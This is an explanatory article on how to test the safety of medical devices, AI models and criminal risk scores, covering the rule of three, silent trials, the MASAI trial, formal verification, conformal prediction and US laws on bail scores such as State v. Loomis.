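If a company tests a medical device on 300 patients and harms none of them, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%. At that rate, a million uses would harm about 10,000 people. The 1% estimate comes from the rule of three, which can also be used to calculate how large a test must be before finding no harm is good evidence of safety.

### The rule of three

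Suppose a device harms each patient with probability *p*, and what happens to one patient tells us nothing about the next. The chance that it harms none of *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

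*p* ≈ 3/*n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in any series lost a limb or died because of a major injury to a blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk of such an outcome still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, and the higher figure corresponds to a series of only about 25 patients.

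The bound is much weaker for subgroups. If 15 of the 300 patients are children, only those 15 cases provide direct evidence about children. The approximation gives a bound of 20%, but it is rough for so few cases, and the exact formula gives 18%. To lower the bound for children to 1%, the company would have to test 300 of them, which would require 6,000 patients in all if it kept recruiting in the same proportions.

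| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Harms this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 181,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, not estimates. A small test has a high bound because it provides little information, not because the device is more dangerous. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a bound chosen to be cautious can backfire when people use it in later decisions. A hospital that treated 18% as the actual risk to children might reject a device safer than the one it already uses. The paper recommends combining the test with what is already known, such as the record of similar devices. This is sensible if the devices are similar, but the conclusion then depends partly on the judgement that they are.

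A safe device can also fail during testing. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 patients without a failure. One failure in 300 raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, so a company that wants to show a rate below 1% usually has to plan for more than 300 patients.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

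By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would shorten the test to 340 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing.

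Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

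A developer's good record doesn't supply the missing evidence either. If a company's last ten products all met a very strict requirement and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet it is 11/12, or about 92%, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. Even that figure holds only if the new product resembles the old ones.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive new inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program handles one input a day and a computer can test ten a second, the test for their requirement takes 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. Many risk scores fit this description. The Dutch inspectorate ran all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through OxRec's formula. But fast testing also requires a fast way to check the answers. The inspectorate could compare the program with its specification, whereas checking a prediction of reoffending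 means waiting up to two years to see what a real person does.

Driverless cars show the limits of testing for events that are rare but not extremely rare. US drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of US drivers.

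Waymo's driverless taxis have since come close to the shorter of these distances on public roads. By June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in several US cities. Waymo reports about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Yet it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. It also drove these miles while carrying passengers, so they could not have served as evidence before the service began.

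### When a large sample is not enough

The rule of three applies only if the test cases are independent and drawn from the population that will use the device. Otherwise, the true uncertainty can be far larger than the one calculated from the formula.

Patients treated in the same hospital are often not independent cases. Suppose the 300 patients come from three hospitals, and whether the device fails depends entirely on the hospital's scanner. The company has then effectively tested only three scanners, and the device could fail with up to 63% of scanners. Usually the dependence is weaker. To account for it, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of patients per hospital and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 100 patients per hospital and a correlation of only 0.05, the 300 patients count as about 50 independent patients, and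 the bound rises from 1% to about 6%. Repeated predictions for one person inflate a sample in the same way. Epic's second sepsis model produces 288 scores for a single patient during a three-day stay.

A good overall result may not hold when the population changes (distribution shift). Suppose the device never harms adults but harms 18% of children, the highest rate compatible with the 15 clean cases. In the tested population, where 5% of patients are children, it harms 0.9% of patients overall. In a hospital where half the patients are children, it harms 9%. Driving tests have the same weakness. The failure-free distance in the driving-safety standard ISO 21448 comes from the same formula, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that this distance counts only if the routes sufficiently cover the hazards cars will meet.

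Repeated use of one test set is harder for an outsider to detect. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model, each of which fails in 1% of cases, and tests them all on the same 300 patients. Each version has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in the test. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the chance that at least one makes none is 63%. The developer can then publish that version's result, which looks the same as if only one version had been tested.

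Developers can correct for repeated attempts with a modest increase in testing if they decide on the number of attempts beforehand. Allowing 20 attempts while keeping the overall risk of a false pass at 5% means limiting the risk to 0.25% per attempt, which requires about 600 clean cases instead of 300. This correction doesn't work if the developer studies the failures and adjusts the model to remove them. The test cases have then helped to build the model, so only new cases can test it. A developer also can't extend a failed test until 300 clean cases come in a row, because almost any device would eventually pass.

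Updates can make earlier test results obsolete. A repair may introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Refitting a learned model can change all its weights at once, so a small update may alter predictions that nobody meant to change. Suppose a hospital uses a device 100 times a day and the manufacturer updates it every 90 days. Each version handles 9,000 cases, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 3,000 but not below 1 in 10,000. The hospital could combine the versions, as Waymo does with its software releases, but the result would then be an average across versions, and a bad one might go unnoticed.

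The last problem is that acting on a model's predictions changes the data used to test it. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the cases. The records then show 20 cases among the 100 flagged patients, so the alerts' success makes the model's positive predictive value appear to fall from 40% to 20%. If the developer refits the model to these records, it may underestimate the danger of early signs of sepsis and stop flagging patients who need treatment.

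Bail scores can have the same effect. If a high score leads to supervision that prevents offences, the score looks too pessimistic. If supervision instead leads police to discover more of a person's offences, the score looks more accurate than it was. A million such records would only let a court measure the altered outcome more precisely. The court needs to know what would have happened without the score, which the Dane County trial could estimate because it randomly assigned which cases came with a printout.

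### Frequent errors and rare injuries

Bail scores are wrong so often that a modest sample can measure their errors well. ProPublica's data included about 1,800 Black defendants who did not reoffend, and COMPAS had flagged 45% of them, with a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. Even 200 such defendants would have given a margin of about seven points, small enough to show that the score often flagged people who were not arrested again.

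The main failures of the justice tools therefore had little to do with sample size. More cases would not have corrected the program that calculated OxRec scores, or revealed the crimes that never led to an arrest. More patients would not have fixed the hospital tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied either, because it predicted cost instead of illness.

For rare injuries from devices, the sample is too small even if every assumption holds. Suppose a surgical navigation system causes a serious injury in one operation in 5,000. A trial with 1,000 patients would have an 82% chance of seeing no such injury, and ruling out that rate would take 15,000 operations without one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had doubled the rate, researchers would need to compare about 118,000 operations before the update with as many after it. The reports about TruDi would therefore be hard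 to interpret even if the number of operations were known.

A hospital can't wait for hundreds of thousands of operations before using a new device, but it can reasonably ask the company to state the smallest risk its test could have ruled out. Of the 34 registered trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, only nine had more than 500 participants. A trial with 500 patients and no injuries can't rule out an injury rate of 0.6%, or 6,000 in a million uses. Other methods, including formal proof, can also check for some software faults without waiting for someone to be hurt.

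### Should a machine have to be safer than a person?

Defenders of automated tools can fairly object that holding machines to a stricter standard than people may keep us dependent on something worse. Nobody requires a surgeon to operate 30,000 times without a serious error before treating patients, or a judge to prove a low rate of mistaken detentions. Littlewood and Strigini accept part of this argument, noting that human surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* makes a similar case for driverless cars. In one of its scenarios, cars that are at first only 10% safer than the average driver, and improve over time, save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070.

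The objection is persuasive against requiring a bail score to have a failure rate of one in a billion. A tool that is wrong in 30% of cases could still be worth using if judges are wrong in 35%. Testing whether the tool makes fewer errors than judges does not require an enormous sample, and a trial the size of Dane County's is probably enough if the improvement is large.

But comparing machines with people does not always make the test smaller. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 275 million miles of driving to show that driverless cars are no worse than human drivers, because human drivers already have few fatal crashes per mile. The comparison also requires a reliable human record. According to Waymo, about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so it has to adjust for them. Courts have a harder problem, because nobody can observe whether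 a person a judge detained would have offended if released.

Errors by people are also less likely to be identical. A probation officer with poor judgement affects one caseload, while the faults in OxRec affected about 43,500 assessments a year across the Netherlands. One repair to a shared program can correct every later score, but only if someone notices the fault. Officers, judges and doctors can share mistakes too, through training or habits picked up from colleagues, and institutions seldom measure those mistakes. That is a good reason to test human decisions more often, but courts still need to check that their software uses the right formula. For OxRec, that check would have required no new defendants and no waiting for outcomes.

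## Which methods would have caught these failures?

Comparing the Dutch probation service's program with the published formula would have exposed the OxRec errors before anyone used the tool. This check takes the least work of the available methods, but it would have missed most of the other failures, which came from a new population, the wrong choice of outcome to predict, or the way people used the score.

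### Comparing the code with the formula

In an independent comparison, someone who did not write the program writes a second version from the published formula and runs both on the same inputs. If the results differ, at least one version is wrong.

Testing OxRec on a few dozen invented people would have caught its errors. Changing one of a person's answers at a time would have revealed the weight of each answer, including the wrong weight for drug misuse. The first invented person with no time in detention would have revealed the swapped formulas. The tester would also need to try every length of detention, because two of the errors cancelled out for short stays. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid recommends repeating the check after every change to an algorithm.

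Correct code can still mislead its users. The inspectorate found no coding errors in the service's three tools for sexual offences, but the software did not calculate the combined score that their manuals require when an officer uses more than one. A risk of 19.6% or more counts as "high" in STATIC-99R, one of the three, while OxRec's threshold for general reoffending is 50%. Officers saw no percentage for STATIC-99R, so they could easily misread its category.

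Outsiders can't make this comparison when a company keeps its formula secret, as with COMPAS. A neural network has no short formula to rewrite, but engineers can run the same images through the laboratory's copy and the hospital's copy and check that the outputs match.

### Local validation and silent trials

A hospital can test a model on its own past records, which is a local form of external validation. In a silent trial, it runs the model on current patients without showing clinicians the results. Both methods check whether the model still works in a new population. The silent trial also checks whether live data reach the model in the form its developers expected.

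*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of children with a swollen kidney and predicts which children will need surgery for an obstruction. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a randomly held-out part of the original data. In a silent trial of 523 kidney scans from August to December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, and it classed every kidney as obstructed.

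The researchers first suspected that differences in the patients had caused the failure. The new patients were younger than those in the original data and more often had an obstructed right kidney. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The researchers then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG before running the model raised the AUC to 0.85.

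That result was not independent evidence, because the researchers had used the same scans to find the fault. They therefore refitted the model and ran a second silent trial with 711 new scans, where the AUC was 0.91. The model identified 97% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly classified 54% of the others as unobstructed. No child's treatment had depended on the faulty version.

Most silent trials reveal smaller losses. *From prediction to practice* reports that the AUC of a model for predicting missed MRI appointments fell from 0.65 to 0.61 over 13 months. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, a system that reads clinical notes to find side effects of cancer treatment also did worse on 884 new notes than on old ones. It agreed with human reviewers about the severity of side effects in 62% of the notes.

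At Michigan's rates, a silent trial of only 1,000 patients would have shown how badly the first Epic Sepsis Model performed. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them locally. Hospitals cannot safely rely on each other's results either, because outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to Tuttle and colleagues. A local test must also exclude scores generated after clinicians acted, or the model will look better than it is.

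*Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends using silent trials to estimate how many alerts staff would receive, but these trials can't show how staff would respond. In Thailand, a silent trial of Google's eye screening would have counted the rejected photographs without revealing that nurses would discourage patients from taking part. Silent trials also can't reveal faults in the label used to score the model. The hospital tool that predicted cost would have passed because its cost predictions were accurate.

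### Subgroup tests and stress tests

Subgroup tests calculate a model's results separately for different groups, as ProPublica did for COMPAS. They take little extra work once the test data exist, but some groups may be too small to give reliable results. Kwong and colleagues found that their repaired model caught at least 95% of obstructed kidneys in every group they could check, including all of those in girls, but only six scans from girls showed an obstruction. By the exact version of the rule of three, the model could miss as many as 39% of such cases and still have a 5% chance of catching all six.

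In a stress test, researchers deliberately change the data or the model and check whether the results change as they should. Zech and colleagues did this by varying the pneumonia rates at two hospitals. A simpler test would be to cover the metal token in each X-ray. If the predicted risk changes, the network was using the token.

Stress tests find only weaknesses that someone thinks to look for. A developer who had never considered chest drains would have had no reason to remove images containing them. Equipment is an obvious thing to vary, but *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* notes that most studies of AI in breast screening use one site and one manufacturer's device.

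Both kinds of test also depend on which outcome they measure. The hospital tool that predicted cost would have passed a subgroup test by race if the test had compared only costs.

### The MASAI trial

A randomized trial tests whether using a model leads to better results than not using it. The Dane County trial found no such benefit from a bail score. MASAI, a much larger trial in Sweden, had more encouraging results for AI in breast screening.

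In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial recruited women at four sites in southwest Sweden, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025).

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They tend to be aggressive and include cancers that the radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*,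 and the rates of cancers found at screening come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

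The AI group also required 44% less reading by radiologists. That is a substantial benefit, since Sweden has too few breast radiologists.

MASAI was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than the usual method. The researchers decided beforehand to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its standard. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer cases, a difference that chance could easily explain.

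The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra cancers found would probably have caused no symptoms before the next screening. Finding some of these early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Results from later screening rounds would help to tell the two kinds apart.

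The effect of AI can depend on how it is used. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection rose by about 4%. In a Korean study, where one radiologist normally reads each image, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review calculates an average across these two studies and MASAI but advises against using that average, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

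Trials are also a poor way to find out why a system fails. A trial of OxRec might have shown no benefit but given no sign that the program had swapped two formulas. Because trials are expensive, *AI as an intervention* recommends running silent trials first.

### Monitoring after release

A hospital can monitor a model's inputs, scores and outcomes to detect changes that happen after the model has passed its tests. The missed-appointment model relied most on the recorded reason for the MRI scan. Staff had left the reason blank for about 13% to 15% of appointments in the earlier data, but for only 5% to 6% by the end of the study. By counting blank entries each month, the hospital could have noticed this change before anyone measured accuracy.

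Changes in the number of alerts are also quick to detect. Suppose a sepsis model normally flags 70 of every 1,000 patients. Chance alone would seldom raise that number above 94, so a doubling like the one at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic would be obvious after 1,000 patients.

Checking scores against outcomes takes longer, but it would have exposed the OxRec swap. Among people who had not been detained, someone with the average risk of 28% would have received a score of about 35%. The service made roughly 3,600 assessments a month, enough to distinguish those two rates. By following up one month's assessments from 2018, it could have found the problem by early 2021, more than four years before the inspectorate's warning.

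Monitoring outcomes is less reliable when people act on a score, because successful treatment makes a correct warning look false. A hospital that doesn't yet know whether alerts help could withhold them for a small random share of patients and compare the results. This would be hard to justify once the hospital had good evidence that the alerts save lives.

Many institutions also lack a plan for acting on what they find. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, cites an analysis in which 84% of frameworks for introducing medical AI covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after release. The review found that guidance often doesn't specify which result should trigger action or who is responsible. The Dutch probation service also had nobody in charge of its algorithms.

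### What formal verification can prove

All the methods so far examine a limited number of cases. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a defined range, including inputs nobody has tested.

For neural networks, the most studied property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Suppose a network classifies an image *x*₀ as class *c*, and *f*ₖ(*x*) is its score for class *k*. The network is robust at *x*₀ if, for every image *x* whose pixels each differ from those of *x*₀ by at most ε,

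*f*_c(*x*) > *f*ₖ(*x*) for every other class *k*

A verifier calculates limits on the network's output. Consider an invented network that receives the brightness of two pixels, *a* and *b*, and flags the image if *y* is above zero:

*u* = max(0, *a* + *b*)

*v* = max(0, *a* − *b*)

*y* = *u* − 3*v* − 0.3

If both pixels are 0.5, then *y* is 0.7 and the network flags the image. If each pixel can then vary by up to 0.1, the lowest possible *u* is 0.8 and the highest possible *v* is 0.2, so *y* cannot fall below 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1. This limit is too low to prove that the network always flags the image.

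But the limit is too pessimistic, because *u* is lowest when both pixels are 0.4, and *v* is then zero. The verifier can get a better answer by splitting the problem in two:

- If *a* is no greater than *b*, then *v* = 0 and *y* = *a* + *b* − 0.3, which is at least 0.5.
- If *a* is greater than *b*, then *y* = 4*b* − 2*a* − 0.3, which is at least 1.6 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.1.

In both cases *y* stays above zero, so the network flags every image in the range. A larger network has many such branches, and 50 of them could produce about a million billion combinations. Verifiers therefore search for tighter limits that make most splits unnecessary.

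Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, show how far verification works in practice. The networks had between 275 and 138 million parameters. The best tool settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, finding proofs for 1,493 and counterexamples for 1,082.

The difficulty depends on the range of input changes as well as the size of the network. Some problems for the largest network allowed only a single pixel to change, and another set of problems covered camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. These ranges are far smaller than the differences between two hospitals' scanners. The competition's vision transformers, a more modern design, had fewer than 80,000 fitted numbers and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

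Verifiers can have bugs too. Under the main scoring rules, three of the seven tools together gave 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool, which samples inputs rather than covering all of them, gave 55 of these answers. Some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another because of rounding.

Proofs about ordinary code are becoming much easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which the language model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Experts had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4. The new proofs cover specific properties. For one library, for example, they show that single-threaded test programs built from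 it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a language model's mistakes matter less here than in most work because a small program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, so the model has to try again. Most of the software around a risk score is ordinary code, including the part of OxRec that chose between the two formulas, and much of it could be verified this way.

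A proof still needs a specification, and someone has to choose the right one. A programmer could have proved that the hospital tool calculated predicted cost exactly as designed, and it would still have been biased against sicker Black patients. An X-ray network could be provably robust to small changes in brightness while relying on a metal token, because those changes leave the token visible. If the network's original answer is wrong, a robustness proof only shows that it gives the same wrong answer for similar images.

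For many medical tasks, nobody can write a specification that defines the correct output. For pneumonia, it would have to define, in terms of pixels, exactly which X-rays show the disease, and developers use learned models because they have no such definition. Researchers worked around this in one set of problems in the competition, designed with medical chatbots in mind. They generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them into lists of numbers and asked for a proof that a small network would correctly classify everything within the range of those numbers. The proof does not cover a patient's question if its wording falls outside that range.

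### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee but works with models of any size. It produces a set of possible answers that includes the true one with a chosen probability.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict a set of possible outcomes for each patient, and wants the set to include the true outcome 90% of the time. It has 99 past patients whose records weren't used to fit its sepsis model. For each of them, it calculates an error, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. It uses the 90th smallest error, say 0.7, as its cutoff. A new patient's set includes every outcome whose error would be no more than 0.7. If the model gives a 20% probability of sepsis, the set contains only "no sepsis". If it gives 40%, the set contains both outcomes, so the doctor can't use it to rule out either.

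The guarantee requires the new patient and the 99 earlier ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 patients is equally probable. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true outcome. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but many of that model's sets will contain both outcomes.

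Exchangeability fails when the hospital starts to treat different patients or changes its scanners, so conformal prediction would not have protected the X-ray network in Indiana. It also fails when a court sets the cutoff using people whom judges released and then applies it to everyone arrested. The guarantee also holds only on average. If 5% of patients have sepsis, the prediction sets could exclude the true outcome for all of them and still include it for 95% of all patients. Setting a separate cutoff for patients with sepsis fixes this, but it requires enough recorded cases.

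### Would simpler models have helped?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues for avoiding opaque models altogether in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). When nobody can follow how a model works, companies often offer a simplified explanation of it. Rudin objects that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, since a perfectly accurate one could replace the model. She also argues that a carefully built simple model is usually about as accurate as a complex one when the inputs are meaningful, as in criminal records.

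One of Rudin's examples is a set of rules derived from the Broward County data. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. They were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could check them without a computer, and a judge could see how much the prediction depends on the defendant's age.

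The philosopher Alex London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), arguing that careful testing of accuracy matters more than an explanation. London points out that doctors often use treatments whose workings nobody fully understands. This is a reasonable defence of a model that has passed a trial like MASAI, but it does little to support one tested only on old records.

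There is also evidence that people don't use transparency well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to predict apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see a simple model's weights understood the model better but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to consider.

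The cases in courts and hospitals partly support Rudin's argument. If Epic had published its first sepsis formula, outsiders could have seen that it used antibiotic orders and asked why. But OxRec's formula was public and fairly simple, and its errors still lasted for years. A readable model is easier to check, but publishing it doesn't ensure that anyone will.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each part. It divides a main claim into smaller claims until each one is specific enough to support with a test, a proof or a record. Nuclear and offshore oil companies have used safety cases for decades.

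For OxRec, the main claim might have been that officers receive a sound estimate of each person's risk. That claim would have needed evidence that the program follows the formula, that the formula is calibrated for people on probation in the Netherlands, and that officers define the inputs as the developers did and know when to depart from the score. The validation study would have supported only the claim about calibration. A reviewer who asked for evidence that the program follows the formula would have found that nobody had properly checked the code.

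A safety case works only if reviewers are willing to reject a weak argument. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. A court or hospital could make the same mistake with a risk score that has been in use for years.

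### The methods compared

In the table, "yes" means the method, used competently, would very probably have exposed the failure. "Perhaps" means it would have done so only if the people using it had examined the right outcome, group, input or moment. Safety cases have no row because they depend on evidence from the other methods.

| Method | OxRec's swapped formulas | Cost in place of illness | Epic's late sepsis alerts | Hospital shortcuts in X-rays | No benefit from the PSA in Dane County |
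|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing code with the formula | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Local validation or silent trial | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Subgroup and stress tests | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Randomized trial | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Monitoring | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| Formal verification | Yes | No | No | No | No |
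| Conformal prediction | No | No | No | No | No |
| Interpretable model | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |

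## What does the law require before a risk score is used on a defendant?

No federal agency has to approve a bail or sentencing score before a US court uses it, whereas many medical devices need the FDA's authorization. State courts and legislatures have set some conditions, mostly about disclosure and periodic testing. The European Union's AI Act requires more evidence before use, but its rules for justice tools do not apply until December 2027, and lawyers disagree about whether those rules cover simple formulas.

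### State v. Loomis

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge received a background report with COMPAS scores that rated Loomis high risk, and cited the scores among other reasons for sentencing him to six years in prison.

Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to due process. According to the state supreme court's opinion, available from FindLaw, the two main objections were that the company's secrecy prevented defendants from challenging the score's scientific validity and that COMPAS took gender into account. According to Midpage's summary, *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the state replied that Loomis had the COMPAS report, with his scores and answers, and could challenge any mistakes in it.

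The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in 2016. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give other reasons that justify the sentence on their own. It accepted the use of gender because this made the scores more accurate. It also required every background report with a COMPAS score to include five warnings:

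1. The company keeps the method of calculating the score secret.
2. The score relies on data about groups, so it cannot identify a particular person as high risk.
3. Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
5. The developers designed COMPAS for decisions that prison and probation staff make after sentencing.

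The court therefore knew that a local test was missing, as Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* also reported, but it ordered a warning instead of a test. A judge who reads the warning learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, and so cannot correct the error. The defendant's right to check the answers helps catch a clerical mistake like the one in Glenn Rodriguez's case, but not a faulty formula.

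The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### Idaho and California

The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) was much stricter as introduced, and would have banned any bail score until tests had shown it to be "free of bias". The score would have had to predict successfully at the same rate for protected groups as for everyone else, with balanced error rates. If the first requirement means equal positive predictive value, Chouldechova's identity shows that no imperfect score could meet both requirements where the groups reoffend at different rates.

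Greg Chaney, the bill's sponsor, said in MuckRock's *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools* that legislators removed the requirement after getting "bogged down" in the technicalities of testing for bias. The law Idaho enacted, *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2019), deals with transparency instead. The Idaho Supreme Court later ordered local testing in *In Re* (2024). California combined testing and transparency in one law, *SB 36* (2019).

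| | Idaho | California |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | The state supreme court must approve the tool; it has approved the PSA and a tool from Virginia | None |
| Test on local data | By 1 January 2030, then every five years | By 2021, then at least every three years |
| Result needed to pass | None stated | None |
| Open to the public | All records used to build and validate the tool | Questions, weights and validation studies |
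| Open to the defendant | Every calculation behind the defendant's own score | The published material |

California's 2019 law set a deadline of 1 January 2021 for the first test, but the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* gives the date as 1 July 2021. An agency without recent data of its own may use data from a similar part of the state.

California law defines "validating" a tool as measuring its accuracy and any bias by gender, race or ethnicity. An earlier draft of the law, published by LegiScan, required that scientific methods had shown the tool to assess risk accurately and minimize unequal effects. Under the final wording, an agency could comply by publishing a study that found its score barely better than guessing, and then keep using the score.

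One California rule requires an agency, before it adopts a tool, to make sure that it will be able to publish the tool's questions and weights. This excludes secret formulas like the one behind COMPAS, so a California defendant should not face the difficulty that Loomis did.

Idaho also approves tools before courts use them, but it relies on evidence from elsewhere. The court found that the two approved tools had been "validated nationally and proven effective". The PSA had similar evidence when Dane County adopted it, but it separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly there. Idaho's courts can use an approved tool for five years before a local test is due.

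Neither state requires anyone to check the software against the published formula, a check that was missing for OxRec. Idaho's rules would make this easier because a defence lawyer can see every calculation and compare each weight with the published one, whereas Dutch officers saw only the final percentage. But the lawyer would need a reason to look, and by then the court would already have considered the score.

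California's periodic test might also find such an error, if researchers check the calibration of the scores the software issued instead of scores they recalculate from the recorded answers.

The California law also leaves the problem of proxy labels unsolved. It requires agencies to measure how well a tool predicts new offences, but the state's annual reports count people charged with new offences, and charges depend on the police and prosecutors. Even so, the R Street Institute think tank's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) recommends that states require an initial validation and regular revalidation, and links to California's law as an example of a revalidation requirement.

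### Michigan's prison pilot

Idaho's and California's rules cover only bail scores, so similar laws elsewhere would not apply to a score used inside a prison. The Michigan Department of Corrections developed a prison scoring system with Recidiviz, a technology nonprofit, and planned to begin testing it in selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026.

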